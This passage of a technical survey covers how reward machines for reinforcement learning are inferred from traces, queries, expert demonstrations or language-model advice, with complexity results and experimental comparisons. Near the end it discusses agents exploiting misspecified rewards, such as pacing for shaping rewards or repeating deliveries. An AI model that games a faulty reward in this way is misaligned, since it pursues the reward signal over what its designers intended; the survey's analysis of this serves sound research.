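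Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to reach three poses. They trained the expert with PPO for 20 million steps and divided the arm's angles and speeds into about 17.4 million discrete states. The weighted version reliably returned the smallest set of consistent machines, even with false negative examples in the data.

### Learning the labels as well

The April 2026 method by Shehab and colleagues also removes the labelling function, so the learner receives only positions and the expert's actions. It replaces the prefix tree policy with a history policy $\pi_h(a\mid s,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the full sequence of positions so far. If the expert acts differently in the same position after two different histories, those histories must again lead to different machine states. The solver now has to choose a label for each position as well as the machine's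 transitions. The user supplies upper limits on the number of labels and states, and can always set the label limit to the number of positions.

The sufficient depth is still $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, because a position determines its label, so the number of combinations in the proof stays the same. But there are far more sequences of positions than of labels. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps already gave 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.8 GB.

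Most of these histories are redundant. If the extra steps in a longer history leave the true machine in the same state, they can't produce a new negative example. The learner doesn't know the true machine, so it uses the machines that are still possible to decide which histories to extend:

1. Solve the problem for short histories and keep a sample of the machines that fit, each with its own labels.
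2. Search at random for pairs of histories that are one step longer and end in the same position.
3. For each pair, count how many sampled machines put the two histories in the same state and how many put them in different states. The smaller of these counts is the pair's score.
4. Look up the expert's behaviour for the 250 pairs with the highest scores. Where the expert acts differently, add the pair as a negative example.
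5. Solve again, and repeat with histories one step longer until only renamings of one machine remain.

In the corridor example, suppose half of the sampled machines give the coffee square its own label and the other half treat it as ordinary floor. The histories "hallway, coffee machine, hallway" and "hallway, floor, hallway" would then get the highest possible score. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the learner can eliminate the machines that treat the coffee square as floor. If the expert acts the same way after both, the learner can't eliminate any machines, because an expert can take the same actions in two different stages.

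The experiments used 4-by-4 grids. In a warehouse task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point without crossing a danger zone. The search started from histories of three steps, and more than 150,000 labelled machines fitted them. With 100 machines in the sample, the search found the true machine and the true grouping of squares by depth 12 in all 15 trials. Choosing pairs at random had ruled out almost no machines by depth 20.

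In the patrol task, the search started at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates. The correct answer was a set of 36 solutions, because the three machine states can exchange names in six ways, and so can the three labels. With 200 machines in the sample, 29 of 30 trials reached this set by depth 13, and with 100 machines, 25 did. Random choice left an average of 378 candidates.

| Patrol task | All histories to depth 9 | Selected histories to depth 13 |
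|---|---|---|
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The gain in memory is much larger than the gain in time, because 2,350 of the 3,545 seconds went into solving the initial problem at depth 6.

In these experiments, the programs could look up the expert's behaviour directly because they had computed the exact policy in advance. With a human expert, each lookup would require recreating a particular history many times to see what the expert does next. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and leave estimation from finite data to future research.

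### Other uses of an expert

Earlier methods required more from the expert or the environment. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with a demonstrator available on demand. L* proposes a sequence of subgoals, the demonstrator carries it out, and the environment reports whether this completed the task. This avoids AFRAI's main difficulty because the demonstrator already knows how to produce the sequences. For successful sequences, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations, from which a neural network learns a reward for each combination of position and automaton state. If the resulting policy doesn't complete the task often enough, L* uses a failed run as its next counterexample.

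On long sequences with repeated subgoals, the policy completed the task at least nine times as often as policies from inverse reinforcement learning with no memory or with simple memory bits. However, this method learns its automaton from the environment's yes-or-no reports on whether sequences succeed. The baselines had no comparable way to get this information, so the gap doesn't measure how much structure demonstrations alone can provide.

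Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned the automaton from demonstrations alone, given a labelling function. They ran LRM's search on the expert's trajectories, then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit rewards to the resulting automaton. The method learned all four delivery and patrol tasks in an office grid, where two standard methods without memory failed. It also learned three of four tasks for a robot arm. The fourth task's true automaton has seven states, and Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search returned a wrong one.

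LRM's objective is risky with expert demonstrations because it relies on exploration to show everything that can happen, and demonstrations show only what the expert does. For the coffee-and-mail task, Saqur and colleagues learned a reward machine with six states, though four are enough. One of the extra transitions exists because the expert happened to cross the square marked $D$ on the way to the coffee machine. The demonstrations were optimal, so the extra structure came from the expert's route, not from a mistake.

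*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* extends the Bayesian approach to reward machines. This approach weighs candidate rewards by how probable they make the demonstrations. The method looks for a good machine with simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less often as it proceeds. It can learn rewards of different sizes, while the earlier algorithm in its grid-world comparison could learn only yes-or-no rewards. Like any Bayesian method, it depends on the prior probabilities it assigns to candidates and on its model of how the expert chooses actions.

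*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* uses demonstrations only to supply missing reward values. According to the 2025 paper by Shehab and colleagues, *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) learns from observed propositions alone, but its tasks have a single goal, and the machine mainly makes rewards more frequent.

### When the expert is imperfect

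The 2025 method can recover the states and arrows even if the expert isn't optimal, as long as the expert's choices depend on the position and the state of some reward machine. An expert who always takes a detour to the office still acts differently with and without coffee, so the learner finds the right stages. The inferred rewards are less robust, because the learner has to assign rewards that make the detour worthwhile. They are also distorted if the expert is just more erratic than the learner assumes. For example, if the true $\lambda$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the inferred rewards are half their real size.

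Habits that involve memory do affect the states. Suppose the expert alternates between two coffee machines for no reason. The expert then behaves differently at the same position depending on which coffee machine it used last, so the solver must create separate states, and the learned machine will include the habit as part of the task. More demonstrations make this worse because they strengthen the evidence for the extra states.

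The opposite error occurs when an expert treats two stages of the task alike. An expert who doesn't know that only the first delivery counts will keep fetching coffee, so the learner will find the two-state machine that rewards every delivery. That machine describes what the expert was trying to do, but it gets the task wrong.

The only real animals in these studies were thirsty mice exploring a labyrinth with water at one end point. Shehab and colleagues inferred a two-state machine from their movements. The mice had never visited most positions in the model or tried most actions there, so about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. Since the maximum-entropy assumption doesn't allow zeros, Shehab and colleagues raised every probability to at least 0.05 before fitting the rewards. The learned machine's policy was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's estimated policy, compared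 with 2.97 for a policy that chooses actions at random. Allowing a third state increased the distance to 2.71. The machine explains little of what the mice did, and it is unclear from these data whether they were following a reward machine at all.

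## What finite traces can determine

Inferring a machine can fail in two independent ways. The search for a machine that fits the traces may take too long, or it may finish quickly but leave many machines that fit equally well. In the coffee task, suppose the sample contains only the traces $(c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1)$ and $(o)$ with reward $(0)$. There are 256 two-state machines with these two labels and rewards of 0 or 1, so a computer can check them all instantly. Sixteen of them fit the sample, but none is correct.

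### The search is hard in the worst case

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some machine with at most $k$ states reproduces a given sample. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but a fast method for finding them would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. As Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022), Gold's theorem is about Mealy machines, so it applies directly to reward machines. They also found mistakes in two later adaptations to automata that only accept or reject, and gave a correct proof.

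Gold's proof turns a logical formula into a sample that a small machine can fit only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. In the corrected version by Lingg and colleagues, the sample forces the automaton's states into a ring, with one state for each clause and one for each variable. Another letter must lead from each clause to a variable that makes the clause true, so finding these transitions amounts to solving the formula.

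A shorter proof uses graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether $K$ colours are enough to colour a set of points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Zhang published the proof in 2020, and *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) retells it. For reward traces, each point and each line has its own label. For each line $e$ between points $v$ and $w$, the sample contains $(v,e)$ with rewards $(0,1)$ and $(w,e)$ with rewards $(0,0)$. Since $e$ earns different rewards after $v$ and after $w$, $v$ and $w$ must lead to different states. Points without a line between them may share a state. The states therefore act as colours, and a $K$-state machine fits the sample exactly when $K$ colours are enough.

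This construction needs many labels, but Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete with two labels, two rewards and a single long episode, even though a reward is observed at every step.

These theorems concern machines of any size. If the numbers of labels and states are small and fixed, even checking every machine takes time proportional to the amount of data. But the number of machines grows quickly with the number of states. With two labels and two rewards, a machine with $k$ states has $(2k)^{2k}$ possible tables, which is 256 for two states, 46,656 for three, 10 billion for five and about $10^{26}$ for ten. This growth is consistent with how steeply ISA's running times rose with the number of states.

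It is also hard to guarantee a machine that is close to the smallest. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1989) shows this for automata that accept or reject. If the smallest consistent automaton has $n$ states, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one with fewer than $n^2$ states, or $n^3$, or any other fixed power, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Dumitru and colleagues extend the result to sets of reward traces. This is why JIRP's fast state-merging version has no guarantee on size, and a cleverer merging rule would not provide one.

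The agent needs correct rewards, though, and a small machine is only one way to predict them. The automata in Pitt and Warmuth's proof count certain symbols modulo a prime number, and other methods can efficiently learn to predict their outputs. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, show that prediction is also hard in general. Their argument uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt messages of their choice and so collect as many pairs of coded and original messages as they like. If a learner could generalise from these pairs, an eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.

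Kearns and Valiant simplify the decoding problem until a finite automaton of moderate size can solve it. A polynomial-time algorithm that learned to predict all such automata would break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The result holds for any form of hypothesis, including neural networks. However, it concerns algorithms that must work for every automaton and every distribution of examples, and the automaton for an office errand is much simpler than one for decoding.

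### Why queries and well-chosen traces help

The colouring sample is hard because, if no line joins $v$ and $w$, the traces may not show whether their labels lead to the same state. The learner has to guess, and each guess limits the others. With membership queries, it could ask for the reward for every line's label after every point. Once the observation table has no gaps, the learner can compare the rows of any two prefixes and no longer has to guess. This is why L* runs in polynomial time. Angluin proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to achieve this.

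A passive learner can do equally well with a characteristic sample, which contains enough evidence to distinguish the states and determine every transition. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* states that RPNI, the algorithm behind JIRP's fast version, runs in polynomial time and returns the correct automaton if the sample is characteristic. Such a sample always exists, its size is polynomial in the size of the automaton, and adding more correct traces to it doesn't change the result.

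For the coffee task with only the labels $c$ and $o$, these eight traces and their rewards are enough:

- $o,o$ and $o,c,o$
- $c,c,o$ and $c,c,c,o$
- $c,o,o,o$ and $c,o,o,c,o$
- $c,o,c,o$ and $c,o,c,c,o$

The traces test every state, and the state reached by every transition, with the continuations $o$ and $c,o$, which together distinguish all three states. The correct machine is the only one with three states or fewer that fits the traces. Larger machines also fit, such as one that gives a reward again for the tenth delivery, and no finite sample can exclude them all. The learned machine therefore always depends on a preference for small machines or a limit on their size.

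An agent can rarely count on having a characteristic sample. The traces it needs depend on the true machine, so it cannot check whether it has them. *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* (de la Higuera, 1997) shows that learning from such samples corresponds to a form of teaching, in which someone who knows the automaton chooses the examples. An agent learning from its environment has no such teacher, and some of the traces it needs may be impossible there. For example, if episodes end at the first delivery, four of the eight coffee traces can never occur.

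Collecting every sequence up to some length is no easier. Pitt and Warmuth cite a polynomial-time algorithm for such complete samples, but they also cite Angluin's proof that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the sequences is missing. OfficeWorld has 256 labels, which give nearly 17 million sequences of length three.

Queries are no more dependable when the agent has to answer them by acting, as AFRAI and Gaon and Brafman's L* learner do.

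### Sixteen machines for two traces

A two-state machine for the coffee task has a table that gives a reward and a next state for each combination of state and label, eight entries in total. The trace $(c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1)$ and the trace $(o)$ with reward $(0)$ together determine four of them.

| State | Label | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $c$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
| $u_0$ | $o$ | 0 | open |
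| $u_1$ | $c$ | open | open |
| $u_1$ | $o$ | 1 | open |

As in the JIRP example, the first arrow must lead to $u_1$. Each of the four open entries has two possible values, which gives $2^4 = 16$ machines. No two of them give the same rewards on all sequences. The true machine is not among them because it has three states. A learner that looks for the smallest machine must therefore return a wrong one.

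More traces do not always reduce the number of candidates. The next table shows the number of smallest machines that fit the sample as it grows. Machines that differ only in their state names count as one.

| Sample | Fewest states | Machines of that size that fit |
|---|---|---|
| $(o)$ and $(c,o)$ | 2 | 16 |
| The same, plus $(c,o,c,o)$ | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus $(c,o,o)$ | 3 | 108 |
| The eight traces above | 3 | 1 |

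A third state adds more entries to fill, so the true machine first appears as one of 108 candidates. JIRP's solver returns one of them without indicating how many others would have worked equally well.

### Sequences that cannot occur

Some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, because no episode can contain a sequence that the environment rules out. The machine that Xu and colleagues learned in the driving task could therefore differ from the true one on such sequences without harm.

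If every episode of the coffee task ends at the first delivery, the agent can still learn that visiting the office without coffee changes nothing and that picking up a second cup earns no reward and does not undo the first. This settles three of the four open entries and leaves two of the sixteen machines. These two differ only in where $o$ leads from $u_1$, which has no effect because the episode ends at that step. Both give the correct reward on every attainable sequence, so they have the same optimal policies as the true machine.

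The difference matters if someone reuses the learned machine in a building where the agent keeps working after the delivery. If $o$ leads back to $u_0$, the machine gives reward for every new delivery, and the agent will keep fetching coffee. If $o$ stays in $u_1$, the machine gives reward for every visit to the office, and the agent will keep walking in and out. The old episodes are consistent with both machines, however many episodes were collected.

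### When the data come from one policy

Recorded data can also lack sequences that the environment permits, because the agent that produced the data never tried them. Murjani and Patel (October 2026) give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include many late deliveries on the route, but they cannot show whether lateness carries over to the next period. A single shipment on the route in that next period would provide evidence, but the planner never sends one.

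Their first theorem makes this precise for regular decision processes. Let $L_M(h)$ be the probability that model $M$ produces the observations in history $h$, given the actions in it. If someone starts with weights $w$ and $w'$ on two models $M$ and $M'$, the odds after seeing $h$ are

$$\frac{w\,L_M(h)}{w'\,L_{M'}(h)}.$$

If the two models assign the same probability to every history the policy can produce, these probabilities cancel and the odds remain $w/w'$. For example, prior odds of 3 to 1 are still 3 to 1 after a million episodes. Someone watching the odds could mistake this for slow learning and wait for more data.

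The problem can remain even when the policy visits every state of the automaton. Murjani and Patel show this with a T-maze reduced to two actions, wait and run. Waiting shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. In the cue model, the automaton remembers the first observation, and running afterwards shows the same side. In the blind model, which has a single state, running shows either side with equal probability. The recorded agent always waits, so its traces cannot distinguish the two models.

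| First step | Second step | Probability, cue model | Probability, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait, left | wait, left | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| wait, left | run, left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| wait, left | run, right | 0 | 1/4 |

The agent enters the left-cue state in half of all episodes and the right-cue state in the other half, so it covers the whole automaton. But the models differ only on rows where the agent runs, and the data contain no such rows. If the agent ran at the second step, a side that matched the cue would double the odds in favour of the cue model, and a mismatch would rule that model out. Ten matches in ten episodes would multiply the odds by 1,024.

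### A test for missing evidence

Murjani and Patel test whether a policy can separate two models by running both automata side by side. Every history leads to a pair of states, one from each automaton, and their algorithm, PEC, searches these pairs.

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
2. For each action the policy can take, compare the probabilities that the two models give to each observation.
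3. If they differ, stop and report the pair and the action. The policy's data can separate the models.
4. Otherwise, add all the pairs that can come next, and continue with the nearest unexamined pair.
5. If no pairs remain, the models are equivalent under this policy.

The T-maze has just three pairs, and the models agree on all of them if the agent can only wait. If it can also run, the models disagree after the first cue, so the missing experiment is to wait once and then run.

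The same search works for reward machines if the reward counts as part of the observation. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can choose $c$ or $o$ freely, and compare the true machine with the two-state machine that rewards every delivery. The machines agree at the start, after $c$, and after $c,o$. After $c,o,c$, the label $o$ earns 1 in the two-state machine and 0 in the true one. PEC would therefore report $c,o,c,o$, the counterexample that L* needed earlier. If the recorded agent only ever fetches one coffee, its available actions depend on its history. The search then needs a third automaton to track the policy, and it fails if no finite automaton can track it.

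PEC examines each state pair at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of state pairs times the numbers of actions and observations. The running time does not depend on episode length, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length. The algorithm gave the same answer as a brute-force comparison of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, including 1,200 that they built to be equivalent. It took 4.65 seconds to certify equivalence on a product of about a million state pairs.

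PEC can also check the assumption behind RegORL's guarantee, that the policy keeps distinct states distinguishable ($\mu_0 > 0$). Murjani and Patel tested this in four small environments, first with a policy that left out an action and then with one that sometimes took it.

| Environment | Restricted policy | Action added | $\mu_0$ before | $\mu_0$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | always waits | run | 0 | 1/2 |
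| Levers whose payoffs rotate after a reward | always pulls lever 0 | lever 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Levers with a secret winning sequence | never pulls lever 2 | lever 2 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Maze that rotates every three moves | never moves | move | nothing to compare | 9/256 |

The assumption failed in the first three environments, and adding the experiment restored it. In the rotating maze, it held only because the motionless agent reached a single state at each time step, so there were no two states to confuse. PEC still found that the data could not distinguish the two candidate models there. A positive $\mu_0$ therefore does not guarantee that the data are enough to answer every question about the environment.

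Taking the missing action more often does not always help. The secret sequence is lever 1 followed by lever 2, so an agent that always pulls lever 2 never completes it and learns no more than one that never pulls it. Choosing experiments one action at a time also fails on this task, because neither pull is informative without the other.

In all four environments, random exploration distinguished the models about as well as the designed experiment, because the required sequences had at most four steps. The designed experiment has a greater advantage when the sequences are longer. In a corridor where the informative action comes at the eighth step, a random walk with two actions finds it in one episode out of 256. JIRP and similar learners keep taking some random actions, so they will find such evidence eventually, but perhaps not within a realistic number of episodes. A learner limited to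 a fixed dataset or an expert's demonstrations cannot collect evidence that is missing from them. For demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues worked out separately which histories are enough.

PEC needs two fully specified models, but in practice their probabilities have to be estimated. Estimates of equal probabilities almost always differ slightly, so an exact comparison would fail to recognize equivalent models. Murjani and Patel instead allow a tolerance, which gave the correct verdicts in their corridor tests with 600 episodes per model. A learner with sixteen candidate machines could compare all 120 pairs this way. Deciding whether a dataset singles out one machine from a whole class, without a list of candidates, remains an open problem.

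## Learned machines compared with hand-written ones

The methods for learning a machine differ in what somebody has to supply before learning starts.

| Method | Event vocabulary | Other inputs | What it infers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | given | reward at every step | smallest machine that fits the stored traces | correct on attainable sequences in the limit |
| AFRAI | given | reward at every step, limit on attempts per query | machine built from query answers | same as JIRP |
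| ISA | given | episode outcomes, limit on edges between two states | smallest automaton with formulas on its edges | stops changing, if a correct automaton is among the candidates |
| LRM | given | rewards, maximum number of states | machine that best narrows down the next label | perfect machines minimise its objective in the limit, but others may too |
| RegORL | not needed | fixed set of equally long episodes | automaton for dynamics and rewards | near-optimal policy from a bounded amount of data |
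| Prob-IRM | given, with probabilities | episode outcomes, maximum number of states | machine that balances size against unexplained traces | none |
| Probabilistic machines | given | rewards from a finite set | chance of each transition | convergence, if label and reward determine the next state |
| Stochastic machines | given | bound on the noise | mean reward on each arrow | correct means in the limit, if the noise hides no differences |
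| DeepSynth | contacts between objects | segmentation program | automaton of contacts | accepts every recorded sequence |
| Expert, with labels | given | expert's policy, maximum number of states | states and arrows, then rewards | policy-equivalent machine, if the policy is exact |
| Expert, raw positions | not needed | expert's policy, limits on labels and states | machine and labels | same, up to renaming |

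These methods need no model of the environment, except for Rens and Raskin's planning version of L* and the step that fits rewards to an expert's behaviour. In eight of the eleven rows, the method starts from a vocabulary that a person chose. A hand-written machine does too, but a bad vocabulary affects learned and hand-written machines differently.

### Missing and surplus events

If the designer of the coffee task leaves out $c$, a delivery and a visit without coffee both produce the trace $(o)$, apart from empty steps. The delivery earns reward 1 and the visit earns 0, so no machine can fit both, however many states it has.

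Corazza and colleagues describe this kind of conflict for random rewards. A learner cannot tell from the traces alone whether random rewards or a missing event caused it. A method designed for random rewards can even hide a missing event by averaging the two cases.

Empty steps can delay the contradiction. Suppose the office is three moves from the start, or seven by way of the coffee machine. Without $c$, the direct trip gives two empty labels and then $o$ with reward 0, while the delivery gives six empty labels and then $o$ with reward 1. The smallest machine that fits both traces cycles through three states, and it rewards the agent for arriving after three empty steps as well as after six. The agent learns to bump into a wall once on the direct route, but it receives no reward, which produces a counterexample. Later machines can keep using the number of steps as a substitute for coffee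 until the agent reaches the office after six empty steps without coffee, at which point no machine fits all the traces.

Surplus events make the learning problem larger, because each one doubles the number of possible labels. For a machine with three states and two rewards, JIRP's formula needs 3,840 variables to encode transitions and rewards when there are eight events, and 7,680 when there are nine.

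The solver also needs evidence to place the extra arrows correctly. If the designer adds an irrelevant event $m$ for passing the mail room, the solver can point the $m$ arrow from $u_1$ to any state until the agent passes the mail room with coffee. If the arrow leads back to $u_0$, the machine predicts that the agent will lose its coffee there. The agent then learns to avoid the mail room, and only a random move is likely to expose the mistake.

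Compressing the traces, as Parac and colleagues do, helps only a little, because the number of possible labels stays the same and surplus events that the agent triggers still take up space in the traces.

ISA labels edges with formulas, which helps more because each additional proposition adds only two candidate rules per possible edge. Even so, irrelevant propositions accounted for most of ISA's learning time on the longer office tasks.

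### The usual result: the same return, later

The original JIRP and AFRAI experiments did not include an agent with a hand-written machine, so the evidence for this comparison comes mainly from ISA and Prob-IRM. When ISA finished in time, its policies performed about as well as those trained with a hand-written automaton.

The 2026 experiments by Parac and colleagues are more informative because they also compare learning speed. Both agents used PPO and received the same noisy detections, but one had a correct machine from the start. On the coffee task, the agent with the learned machine took longer to reach the same return, and the delay grew with the noise. It had to collect episodes before it could learn a useful machine, and it restarted its policy whenever the machine changed.

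But the agents with learned and hand-written machines learned equally fast on the WaterWorld task of touching red before green, with blue at any time. The agent with the learned machine had a clearly lower final return only on the four-place task at the highest noise level.

### A learned machine that beat the correct one

However, when Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy, the agent with the learned machine outperformed the one with the hand-written machine on the coffee task, even though the hand-written machine described the task correctly.

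The hand-written machine has an edge from $u_0$ to the success state for squares that contain both coffee and the office. Because both sensors are noisy, the agent assigns some probability at every step to both events having just happened, and so moves a little of its belief from $u_0$ to the success state. That belief never moves back, because no edge leaves the success state.

The program ends an episode as soon as the agent's combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5. If 0.2% of the belief outside the success state moves into it at each step, the total passes 0.5 after 347 of a possible 500 steps. The episode then ends as if the agent had finished, even if it has delivered nothing.

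According to Parac and colleagues, belief in success built up more slowly in the learned machine, which led to fewer false endings and made the policy easier to learn. This is plausible, since Prob-IRM had fitted that machine to noisy traces, while the designer had written the other for perfect labels. But the result comes from one task and depends on the stopping rule. An agent that required near-certainty before it stopped would lose fewer episodes to false endings, and the hand-written machine might then perform as well as the learned one.

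### Hand-written machines that demand too much

A designer can also write a machine that leads to success but rules out better ways of getting there. In CraftWorld, an agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A machine that requires wood, then iron, then the factory gives no credit for a rope bridge, even if grass is much closer.

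In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) build a single machine from all the plans for a task. The designer lists high-level actions, with what each one requires and produces, and a planning algorithm finds all the ways to combine them. The bridge task has two plans, and each allows its two materials in either order, which gives four sequences.

The states of the machine are the possible beginnings of these sequences. The first event can be collecting wood, iron or grass, and four ordered pairs of materials are usable. Adding the initial state and the goal gives nine states, compared with four for a single sequence. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

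Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any one of the plans, because the larger machine permits everything the smaller one does. The larger machine's best policy is also the fastest possible in the environment if the vocabulary covers the events on some fastest route and one of the plans allows them in that order.

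If the designer forgets to include grass, this second guarantee fails because the machine includes only the iron bridge. The agent completes the task by a longer route, and no trace contradicts the machine. So a missing event can go unnoticed in a planned machine, but in a learned machine it eventually makes exact inference impossible.

The experiments used ten 41-by-41 maps for each of three tasks, and each agent trained for 10 million steps. The agents with all the plans earned the highest rewards but took longest to converge.

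| Machine built from | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| all plans | 60 |
| the plan for the gem | 60 |
| the plan for gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| the plan for gold by iron bridge | never finished |

The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so the construction suits tasks with a short list of high-level actions.

Hand-written rewards for progress carry their own risk. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, point out that ordinary machines accept only yes-or-no events, so they cannot use a distance directly. In one of their designs, the agent earns a small reward $r$ whenever it gets closer to its target, and a larger reward $R$ on arrival. This sped up learning. But if there are two suitable targets in opposite corners, every move brings the agent closer to one of them, and a trip of $T$ steps earns

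$$\gamma^{T-1}R + r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Shorter trips earn more only if $r < R(1-\gamma)$. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $r$ must be below 0.1. If the designer chooses $r=0.2$, pacing back and forth forever is worth 2, twice as much as arriving.

### Advice from a language model

Another option is to let a language model propose the structure and check it against the agent's traces. LARL-RM, the 2024 method of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, does this with JIRP. It prompts the language model for instructions, has it match them to the given propositions, and turns the result into an automaton that accepts or rejects label sequences. The solver then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the stored traces and never gives a positive reward at the end of a rejected sequence.

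In the coffee task, good advice would accept only sequences that end at the office after a pickup. After the first delivery, JIRP alone would propose a one-state machine that rewards every visit to the office. The advice rules out that machine immediately, so the agent doesn't have to visit the office without coffee to learn that the visit earns nothing. But the advice specifies only where rewards are possible. It also accepts $c,o,c,o$, so the agent still has to discover that a second delivery earns nothing.

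If the language model instead suggests fetching mail, the first successful coffee delivery ends in a rejected sequence. LARL-RM then drops the advice, adds the trace to its prompt and asks again. It has a fixed budget of requests, after which it can continue without advice. The convergence proof therefore works even if the language model always gives the worst possible answer. Episodes must last at least

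$$\max\{\,2|M|(|A|+1)\,n_{\max},\ |M|(|A|+1)^2\,\}$$

steps, where $n_{\max}$ is the number of states in the largest advice automaton. With three states of advice for the coffee task in OfficeWorld, this raises the requirement from 1,728 steps to 2,592.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested LARL-RM with GPT-3.5 on two simulated driving tasks, with five runs each, and report that it converged 30% faster with the language model's advice than without it. In the second task, several routes led to the destination, but the language model's first automaton required passing through one intersection. A counterexample led to a corrected automaton, and learning was still faster than without advice. When they did not let the language model revise wrong advice, learning could be slower than with no advice. Both tasks involve ordinary traffic rules, which a language model has probably learned, so the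 results don't show how much advice helps with an unfamiliar task.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, give the language model a smaller role. Their learner finds two small automata that fit the known examples, picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the language model whether that sequence is acceptable. The language model can answer yes, no or unsure, and known examples always override its answers. The "unsure" option improved the results, because without it the language model tended to make up an answer.

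In the main example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot must avoid lava and reach a charger. The written description omits a third rule, that a wet robot has to dry off before charging, but the expert's detours imply it. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to find the right automaton consistently. They had also tried asking for a whole automaton at once, and got a seemingly random structure.

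By October 2025 that approach worked much better. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the whole machine, the code that detects its events, and a description of each stage. A second language model criticised the drafts, and a person could step in. With these machines, agents solved long tasks in grid worlds and mined a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, where the same learner without a machine made little progress. The main experiments did not include a machine written by an expert, so they don't show whether generated machines are better than hand-written ones. ARM-FM also never revises a machine in response to the agent's traces, so it lacks LARL-RM's protection against bad advice.

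### Readability, reuse and designer effort

Papers on reward machines often present readability as an advantage. Parac and colleagues call the structure interpretable, and Creus Castanver and colleagues call their machines interpretable and easy to modify. Neither paper includes a test of whether people could read a machine and predict its rewards.

One informal example suggests that people can check a reward machine for errors. In a task with a locked door, a person noticed that GPT-4o's machine did not allow for the agent dropping the key, and asked for the missing transition. That machine was probably easier to check than a learned one, because it had named events and a written description of every stage, whereas a learned machine has states called $u_0$ and $u_1$ and possibly some arbitrary transitions.

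Creus Castanver and colleagues measured reuse across tasks. Their agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's description, so it can apply what it learned in one task to similar stages in another. With ten tasks at once, only the version with both these encodings and the machine's rewards kept a high success rate. In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar stages, without further training. The language model wrote a new machine for the third task, so only the policy was reused.

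Learned machines have been shown to work in a narrower range of settings. ISA and Prob-IRM learned machines that worked across many maps of the same task, but a new task requires new traces. Varricchione and colleagues note that such methods also need some successful episodes, which may be rare. By contrast, a planner can use the same list of actions to produce a machine for a new goal before the agent has tried anything.

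The evidence on designer effort is partial. Creus Castanver and colleagues recorded that people had to intervene in three of seven groups of tasks.

| Task | What the person changed |
|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | added the transition for a dropped key |
| Find a key among several rooms | suggested rewards for entering new rooms |
| Robot-arm tasks | rescaled rewards, because the robot grasped objects without moving them |

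The machines for the other four groups needed no changes, including 1,000 machines that only another language model had checked. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may need less help. The record lists interventions but not hours. There is no similar record for learned machines, where much of the work goes into the vocabulary and the event detectors. Shehab and colleagues call specifying a machine and its labelling function by hand "a daunting task". Their 2026 method avoids that work, but someone must provide an expert whose behaviour the learner can query.

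## Whether a learned machine reveals a faulty reward

A misspecified reward function rewards an agent for something its designer did not want. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward function misspecified if the policy that the agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. The same reward function can therefore be faulty in one setting and harmless in another. For example, if the code for the coffee task rewards every delivery, the agent will keep fetching coffee unless each episode ends at the first delivery.

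### A faithful copy of the fault

One argument holds that a learned machine cannot help, because it only mirrors the reward. Wu and colleagues require an inferred machine to predict the reward correctly on every history that can occur. The traces record the rewards the code gave, not what the designer intended. If the code rewards a second delivery, a machine that predicts no reward for it is wrong by the learner's standard, and the next counterexample will eliminate it. JIRP's convergence theorem then guarantees that the fault ends up in the machine. Learning the machine quickly also helps the agent exploit the fault sooner.

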